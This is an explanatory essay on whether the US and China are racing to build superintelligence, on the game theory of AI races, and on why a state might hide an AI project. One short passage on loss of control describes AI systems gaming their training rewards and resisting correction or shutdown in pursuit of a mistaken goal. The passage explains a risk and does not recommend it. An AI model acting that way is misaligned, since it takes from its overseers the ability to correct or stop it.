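# The US–China AI Race and the Risk of Secret National Projects

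## What are an AI arms race and a secret national project?

An AI arms race is a competition in which states try to build more powerful AI than their rivals, and each state's progress gives the others a reason to hurry. A secret national project is an effort by a state, or by companies under its direction, to build powerful AI while hiding from rivals that the effort exists, how capable its system is, or what the system does. Writers on both subjects mostly have the United States and China in mind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes only these two countries in its game-theoretic model because of the "immense concentration of computational infrastructure and talent" that the most advanced systems would require.

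Scholars disagree about whether the United States and China are racing. The worry about a race is that one country could secretly build a very powerful system, partly from ideas and models the other had made public, and that the other would find out too late to respond.

In this sense, secret national projects exclude government programmes whose existence, results and uses are publicly known, and models that companies keep to themselves for commercial reasons. But a private project becomes a secret national one if a government orders the company to classify research it was already doing, even if no staff or buildings are added.

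### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes ideas about how to design and train it, a lot of data, compute (the processing power used for training), and skilled staff to make these work together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, attributes recent progress to more compute, better algorithms and larger, cleaner datasets, according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation, and a machine doing a billion of them per second would need about three billion years to do 10^26.

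A model starts as a huge collection of random numbers. In the first stage of training, software feeds it stretches of text, compares its prediction of the next word or fragment with the real one, and adjusts each number slightly to improve the prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the predictions become good, which requires a lot of knowledge about the world. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model for particular kinds of work. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to a reward, given for example when a program passes its tests. Gains increasingly come from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the same review by the German technology site heise.

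The numbers left at the end of training are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights, enough chips and some fairly ordinary software can run the model without the training data, the original staff or the money that went into training. The weights are a file, so copying them costs next to nothing, and an owner can run as many copies at once as its chips allow. A developer that needed a vast data centre to train a model can usually run a very large number of copies in the same building the day training ends.

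*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, therefore treats both weights and chips as strategic assets. It predicts that a country's power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them, since large numbers of AI agents working without rest would do the work of a skilled labour force. Ideas cross borders in published papers and weights can cross on a disk, but a state has to buy, manufacture or smuggle its chips.

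### AGI, superintelligence and the predictions around them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the threshold at the level of "the most competent humans". *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, requires that a system be able to substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap might be as wide as the one between people and field mice.

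An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. Supposedly, AI helps researchers build a better model, that model does more of the research, and its successor arrives sooner. AI could improve algorithms, chip designs, or the factories that make chips. Software can change in days, while a chip factory takes years to build, so a fast explosion would probably have to begin in software. A lead of a few months at the start might then become very large.

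That possibility gives the race its military importance. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a sudden cyberattack, but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be safe even from nuclear retaliation, perhaps because its AI could locate every enemy missile submarine or run an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them.

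Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. This can happen without malice, because developers train systems by rewarding behaviour they can measure, and a capable system may earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. Many theorists also argue that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction.

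Superintelligence, a full intelligence explosion, a decisive advantage won through AI and an irreversible loss of control are still predictions. AGI is harder to classify because a few researchers think it has already arrived. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasters have since predicted much earlier dates.

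As of December 2026, two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen sources for Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article. One of these models, a research version of Anthropic's Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years. The internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. AI also writes most of the labs' code. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code in April, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of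 Its New Code* (2026).

These figures may show the start of the loop, but writing code is only one part of research. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic later judged its Claude Fable 5.1 model to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" in AI research. The company was assessing its own product, but outside testing by the evaluation group METR produced consistent findings.

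### Why states that fear each other race

No world government protects one state from another, so each looks after its own safety. But the steps one state takes to protect itself can make its rival less safe, and the rival takes similar steps in response. The scholar John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Both sides can end up more heavily armed and more frightened, even if neither wanted to attack.

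The dilemma is worst when defensive and offensive weapons look alike and when attacking is easier than defending. Defensive and offensive AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a country's own networks so that engineers can repair them will also find flaws in a rival's networks, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is used to design medicines or weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was falling behind. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. Some analysts expect it to make new biological weapons easier to invent, while others expect it to strengthen cyberdefence.

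Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, helps explain when such fears produce a race. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950. Police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

Abraham and colleagues apply this reasoning to AGI. Two countries choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. Each can hold back, developing at a normal pace with normal precautions, or race, moving faster and spending less on reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the country that held back still has a chance x of being first,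 where x is less than one half. If either country races, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from shared disasters such as loss of control, misuse of the technology or a great-power war.

The table uses the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4. Each pair lists State 1's payoff first and State 2's second. A country that races alone can expect 3/4 of 10 plus 1/4 of 2, which is 8, minus the shared cost.

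| State 1 | State 2 | Small shared danger (c = 1) | Large shared danger (c = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Hold back | Race | 3, 7 | 0, 4 |
| Race | Hold back | 7, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Race | Race | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

When the danger is small, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. The same is true for State 2, so both race and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises to hold back would do little to solve it, since each state would gain by breaking its promise.

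With the large danger, State 1 does better to hold back if State 2 holds back, by 6 to 4, and better to race if State 2 races, by 2 to 0. So there are two stable outcomes, both states holding back or both racing, and both states prefer the first. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The situation becomes a coordination game when c exceeds (1/2 − x)(A − B), which is the expected gain from being the only one to race, before subtracting the shared cost. Here that gain is 2.

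Fear of a shared disaster therefore doesn't end the race by itself. It makes restraint worthwhile only for a state that trusts its rival to show restraint too, which is why Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Under the table's payoffs, when c is 4, a state does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is also holding back is above one half. In general, that chance must exceed the gain from racing alone divided by c, so if c were 20, just over 10 percent would be enough. A state that suspects its rival of running a hidden project will estimate a lower chance, and may start racing against a project that doesn't exist.

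The RAND table may understate the case for restraint because it assumes that both countries suffer the full harm whenever either one races, even if the careful country wins. Under that assumption, holding back after a rival has started makes nobody safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on the precautions of whichever state wins, and if the potential harm is great enough, pausing can be rational even while the other side races. They add that governments act on the harm they perceive, so a state that thinks the danger is small will race however large it really is.

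### What a state can hide

The simplest thing for a government to hide is a project's existence. Suppose a ministry builds a data centre, registers it as a commercial cloud business, and trains a frontier model there with staff officially reassigned to weather forecasting. The rival country has no particular reason to look at that building, and may keep to a slower pace because it wrongly believes both sides are holding back.

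A state can also admit to a project but hide how capable its system is. It might release a good model every few months while keeping a much better one for internal deployment (use inside its own organisation). Companies already hold models back, though not always secretly. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal system called "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger than its best public model and that it had no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it. A government could choose not to, and a rival that judged the programme by its public models would underestimate it.

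A state can also hide what its system is used for. A government could openly run a strong programming model, which foreign experts have tested and roughly understand, while secretly using a thousand copies to break into the computers that control a rival's power grid. Rendall and colleagues warn that clandestine cyberattacks could lead a country to enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. Because the copies would run on the same weights and chips as the public service, the government would need to hide only their instructions, not a building or a model.

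## Are the United States and China racing to build superintelligence?

The United States and China are competing over AI, but public evidence doesn't show that both governments are racing to build superintelligence. The American government says it is in a race, but mostly for market share, military strength and technical leadership. The Chinese government puts most of its public effort into spreading AI through the economy. Companies in both countries are trying to make AI that can improve itself, which could lead to superintelligence whether or not either government has decided to pursue it.

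### Evidence for a race

In 2025 the Trump administration published its main AI policy statement, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. According to its first line, the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's critical history of the race idea, reports that the administration promised to remove regulations, speed up the building of AI infrastructure, discourage state AI laws and get government departments to buy AI faster. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2026 Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States would stay ahead of China.

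These statements do not define winning. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said it meant the world would run on American technology instead of China's. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The Biden administration had come closer to racing for AGI itself. Some of its senior officials wanted to restrict chip exports to China partly because they worried that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance.

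The evidence about China comes mainly from companies. Several now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, launched a "Touch High" plan for AGI research in July 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026).

In September Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, wrote that the company's GLM-5.3-Flash model had spent two weeks improving the software that runs it, roughly tripling the work the system could handle. In one case the model found why data transfers were delaying other tasks, and its fix cut the overhead from more than 30 percent to less than 1 percent. Human engineers still set the goals, built the tests and reviewed every high-risk change. Tang said Zhipu was far from full recursive self-improvement but that the smallest version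 of it already existed. A week earlier the company had raised 33.5 billion yuan and set aside 60 percent of it for self-improvement, according to *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told policymakers and investors at a state-backed technology forum that there was now a practical path to AI "self-evolution" (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*). In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies set out a route to self-improving AI in a report titled "The Last AI Built by Humans", according to CNA's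 *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

A company can want self-improving AI without racing to build superintelligence. Zhipu would gain from tripling its throughput even if its models never got much smarter, because it could serve more customers with the same chips. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Still, if the self-improvement loop works, it will work regardless of why the company started it.

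### Evidence against a race

China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI across industries to boost the economy and ease the country's demographic problems. China's Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only promises to "explore development paths" for it. The country's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which mattered mainly because whole economies came to use them. Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to bring the country's compute under central control, which a large state-led AGI project would need.

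In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan writes that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress", namely efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical machines. He attributes this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to constraints on the industry, including a shortage of advanced chips.

Spending also supports this conclusion, though less clearly than before. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. Zhipu then raised more than twice its earlier total in a single fundraising in September.

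Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. A Chinese AGI programme that followed their ideas might centre on robots, and an American analyst looking for one enormous training run could overlook it.

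American policy doesn't fit a race to superintelligence very well either. In December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would approve exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world would be unlikely to let its main rival buy the hardware to build it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the exports by arguing that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is close, and that otherwise they mostly shut American firms out of the world's largest chip market. The article's claim that AI progress had plateaued has since proved wrong, which weakens its defence of the exports, but it may still describe the administration's thinking fairly well.

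Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip rules as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently been racing. But after they wrote, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before Trump met Xi in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. They qualify this by saying China isn't obviously talking or behaving like a racer "at any rate in public".

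Even if they are right, China may not be holding back. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon, and thinks Beijing does not intend to slow down just because Americans are worried about their own systems. A country that never set out to build superintelligence first could still do so by releasing a slightly better model every few months.

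### Where the story of a race came from

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". "When the Chips Are Down", a 2026 paper he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the story's history. The Transformer article, by one of the four, sets out much of their evidence.

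American fears about Chinese AI grew rapidly in 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

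Defence companies also found the argument useful. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Wang marked Trump's inauguration in 2025 with a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that "America Must Win the AI War".

Other companies used China as a reason to avoid regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the AI Action Plan and tied every proposal to China, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

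People have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants tighter limits on chip exports so that China doesn't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

Transformer attributes the spread of the idea not only to companies but also to think tanks, a government commission chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as the article acknowledges.

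All this is good evidence about who promoted the story and what they stood to gain, but much weaker evidence that the story is false, since a company can profit from an accurate warning. A sales pitch from 2017 is also weak evidence about Chinese labs in 2026, some of which now say they want AI that trains itself. The critics' argument is strongest against claims about the Chinese government's goals, because there they can cite what Beijing has published and done.

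The argument that Beijing has no plan to build superintelligence also works less well against people whose case for a race doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel says that the competition is "unavoidably already underway" and that the United States should seek decisive technical superiority. He is mostly concerned with military AI, surveillance, biotechnology and what he sees as China's poor safety culture, and he describes superintelligence as theoretical. In his view, near-equality with an uncooperative China would lead both countries to lower their standards, so a bigger American lead would be safer. These views are compatible with Beijing having no plan to build superintelligence.

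Talk of a race might also help start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel forced to race if Americans keep saying that a race is on. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant complained that its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In the RAND game, restraint depends on trust, and official talk of dominance weakens that trust.

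### What public plans can't reveal

The best reply to the sceptics is that they rely on what China says in public. No government would announce a secret project in its industrial strategy, so the AI+ Initiative would probably read the same even if Beijing had a classified project to build superintelligence. The lack of any mention of AGI is therefore only slight evidence against such a project. Similarly, American officials' statements that they don't believe in imminent AGI are only slight evidence against a secret American project.

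Intentions can also change much faster than strategies and five-year plans. China already has the engineers, the companies and many chips, so its leaders could quickly decide to pool them, though carrying out the decision would take longer. Trump went from expecting no guardrails on AI in September 2026 to announcing joint ones in November.

This reply gives a reason for uncertainty but no evidence that a secret project exists. If modest official language counted as a cover story, nothing China said could count against the suspicion. Evidence that is hard to fake deserves more weight. Moving a large share of a country's AI chips into one programme would disrupt many companies, so the absence of any such move is stronger evidence than the wording of a plan. Even that isn't conclusive, because a government could instead give secret orders to one company that already had enough chips.

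### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is a little ambiguous, and jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean an "intelligence burst".

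Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. His comment doesn't imply that the leadership has adopted a new position, and others may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. At the least, the editors of a leading Party journal now consider the danger a respectable enough subject to publish.

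Chinese officials had already warned in a government AI safety framework that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*.

The *Qiushi* essay doesn't call for slowing down, and its warning could support either restraint or racing. A leader who fears an intelligence explosion might want an agreement to prevent one, or he might conclude that if one is coming, it should happen in China, under people he trusts. The essay does make it harder to argue that Beijing doesn't take superintelligence seriously and therefore isn't racing to build it.

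### The Trump–Xi meetings of autumn 2026

At a three-day summit in Washington in late September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On the morning of 24 September, Trump had already said that he expected no moves towards guardrails. He said that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

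The two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Through the channel, either government could warn the other about a runaway system or ask about a suspicious one, but it would have no way to check the answer.

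The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As a result, when Trump says "super intelligence" in later statements, he may mean AI far beyond human ability or just AI.

They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, back in Washington, he said he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs quotes him. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since a deal between two countries isn't global regulation. Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military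 decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China's official account is more cautious. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report attributes this view to Xi and does not indicate that Trump agreed. It does not mention guardrails or military decisions. In his only reported remark on AI, Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence", where the term "super intelligence" probably reflects the new vocabulary.

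Xinhua reported one agreement between the two sides, to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", so its omission of guardrails is noticeable. The report is short, and the leaders may have reached an informal understanding that Beijing didn't want to publicise. But someone relying on the Chinese account couldn't tell what Beijing had promised to do about guardrails or whether it had kept its word. Neither government's account includes any limit on how capable an AI system may become.

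### How to recognise a race to superintelligence

Big budgets, new data centres and speeches about winning would all appear in ordinary industrial competition. Other developments would be harder to explain commercially.

| What to watch | Ordinary competition | A race to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Companies keep their own chips and rent out spare capacity | The state moves chips from many companies into one programme |
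| Use of compute | Most of it serves paying customers | Developers turn customers away so that AI can do more AI research |
| Publication | Companies share models and methods to attract users and staff | Leading researchers stop publishing, and new models stop appearing |
| Chip exports | Rules loosen and tighten along with trade talks | The exporting country accepts large losses for years to keep chips from its rival |

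Both governments' actions on chips and exports still look more like ordinary competition than a race to build superintelligence. It is harder to tell whether the companies are racing. Zhipu contributed one of the fixes from its September project to open-source software that anyone can use, which would be odd if it were racing for world domination. The unreleased models at the leading American labs could be an early sign of a race, but a developer may also keep a model back because it is unsafe or too expensive to run.

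Any one of these changes could have an innocent explanation. A company might stop publishing to protect a product, and a government might take over chips because of a shortage. It would be much more worrying if China's best-known AI researchers stopped publishing in the same few months that their employers stopped renting out chips.

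## Why would a state build a powerful AI system in secret?

A state would have reason to hide an AI project if it thought that finishing second was dangerous and that its rival would interfere with any effort it could see. But secrecy keeps out investors, recruits and critics, and a system that rivals don't know about can't deter them. These drawbacks are greatest when a state hides the project's existence, so it would more likely run a publicly known programme and hide its best model or how it uses that model.

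### From a rival's progress to a hidden project

In the usual account of how a secret project might begin, a government sees its rival's AI improving and concludes that finishing second would be dangerous. It expects that an open effort would provoke the rival into speeding up, restricting exports, stealing the work or attacking, so it works in secret. The evidence for the later steps in this account is weaker than for the earlier ones.

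Governments watch each other's AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios column reporting that Biden officials were blunt in private that every risk "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". It also cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns.

Some influential people also believe that finishing second would be dangerous, though it is far from clear that they are right. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get advanced AI first, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). But James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, that AGI would give a state only limited power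 to coerce a rival with well-organised nuclear forces. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the think tank CNAS by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, adds that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail.

In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a mistaken belief would be enough to start a secret project. But he also suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, expecting China to make better use of it. In that case, they would care more about having good spies in American labs than about building a secret lab.

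Some of the reactions a state might fear from its rival are more likely than others. Export restrictions already cover both chips and chipmaking machines. Theft is also reasonable to expect. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, reports that leading AI companies are years away from reliably stopping skilled government hackers.

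A rival might well speed up too, although it is hard to tell how much of its progress is a reaction. Whether a rival would attack is conjecture. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes wants American officials to rehearse stopping a Chinese AGI project, and that his report discusses sabotage and even military strikes on data centres. But these are a think tank's proposals, and no state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's data centres to keep it from reaching AGI.

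The step from fear to secrecy is the most speculative, because a frightened government has other choices. It could guard its data centres, build spares, threaten to retaliate, or try to reassure its rival. Mueller lists concealment as one of many defensive measures. A later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends making the American AI industry resilient, which would make an attack less tempting. Resilience would also reduce the industry's need for secrecy, since it could survive an attack.

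One motive for secrecy doesn't depend on any of these steps. A government that uses AI to break into a rival's networks has to hide the operation, or the rival will cut off its access. States already keep their hacking secret for this reason, and would presumably do the same when using AI.

### What secrecy costs

A state that wants its AI to deter an attack has to let its rival know about it, but it doesn't have to reveal everything. If Beijing demonstrated a particular flaw in an American power company's computers, the company would fix it and Beijing could no longer exploit it. Beijing would do better to show foreigners that its models were very good at finding such flaws, and keep secret the ones they had found.

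A secret project would also be hard to fund. Investors in Stargate, a privately funded American data-centre venture, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, while the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). Investors expect products and customers, so a government that hid a project of Stargate's size would have to find the money itself and keep it out of its published budget. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judges a fully state-run American project very unlikely because of its cost, the legal challenges and the government's lack of recent experience with such projects.

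A government could avoid much of this by leaving a successful company in place. The company would keep selling good models to the public, which would bring in revenue and attract staff, while secretly giving its best model to the state.

Isolation also slows research. A hidden team can read whatever its rivals publish, as Soviet physicists read American work on the bomb, but it can't send them a draft or ask them why an experiment failed. Inside the project, security rules limit what teams can tell each other, so one team may spend months on a problem that another has already solved.

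Secrecy may harm safety most by cutting off outside criticism, because independent testers, academics and journalists find some of the faults that developers miss in their own systems. AI Frontiers argues that a secret military programme would rule out the open research needed to learn how to control superintelligence, and would exclude the public and its representatives from the decision to build it.

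A closed project could replace some of this criticism. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that an American government project give worried staff a way to raise objections anonymously and have someone else argue their case. A board of technical experts would have legal power to stop the project from training a new model. These would be real checks, but in a secret project the board members would need security clearances from the government they were supposed to restrain, and they couldn't take their concerns to the press.

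Even a government that saw the value of openness might not want to be the first to open up. Sarah Kreps, also writing in the RAND collection, thinks uncertainty about a rival's AI is more dangerous than the AI itself, because states assume the worst about what they can't see. She would like each side to reveal enough for the other to follow its progress. But she accepts that a state that opens up alone may be at a disadvantage.

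Each of these considerations bears differently on whether a state would hide a project's existence, its system's capability or the system's use.

| Consideration | What it favours |
|---|---|
| A rival might speed up | Hiding capability, since mediocre public models alarm nobody |
| A rival might cut off supplies | Hiding existence, since a seller can't refuse a buyer it can't identify |
| A rival might steal the work | Hiding capability, since thieves want the best system |
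| A rival might attack | Hiding existence, since an attacker needs a target |
| A victim might block an operation | Hiding use |
| Deterrence requires a display | Showing existence and some capability, while hiding use |
| Investors and recruits want to see results | Showing existence and good products, while hiding the very best model or its use |
| Isolation slows research | Hiding only use, which few researchers need to know about |
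| Outsiders catch safety problems | Hiding nothing from the people who test the system |

Hiding a project's existence helps mainly against embargoes and attacks, so a state would probably go to that trouble only if it took those threats very seriously. Hiding a project's capability is much easier, since a company only has to keep its best model unreleased.

### The mistaken fear of a German bomb

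The Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, began largely as a response to a secret German project. Scientists in Berlin discovered in 1938 that the uranium atom could be split. According to *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014), in April 1939 the German government held a secret conference, started a uranium research programme and banned uranium exports. Leading physicists later warned Roosevelt that the Germans might be as much as two years ahead.

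The historian Wellerstein (2015) writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that American scientists were most afraid of a German bomb in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The American bombs would take a year longer. Compton had seen no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed, correctly, that German scientists were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues.

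But the German government had concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. It gave the work a lower priority just as the Americans were moving from research to production, and German scientists continued with fairly small-scale work on reactors.

The American government put part of the Manhattan Project's money into an account that it kept secret even from Congress and the Cabinet, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, did brief a few members of Congress in 1944.

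The Allies learned the truth about Germany gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had decided that the German programme was making no real progress. Its agents could follow Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, all too easily, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But Germany had enough raw material, according to repeated reports, and its scientists had taken an early interest. Groves would not disregard the danger until someone explained these facts away.

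In February 1944 Stimson told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was speaking of the race in the past tense. In November the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers that followed the Allied armies through Europe, captured German documents in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. He later called the evidence "irrefutable", but Wellerstein writes that Goudsmit wanted confirmation at the time and that Groves wasn't entirely convinced until the spring of 1945.

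By then the project could continue without a German rival. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, eight months after the discovery in Strasbourg, and used the next two on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, once it was clear that there was no race with Germany.

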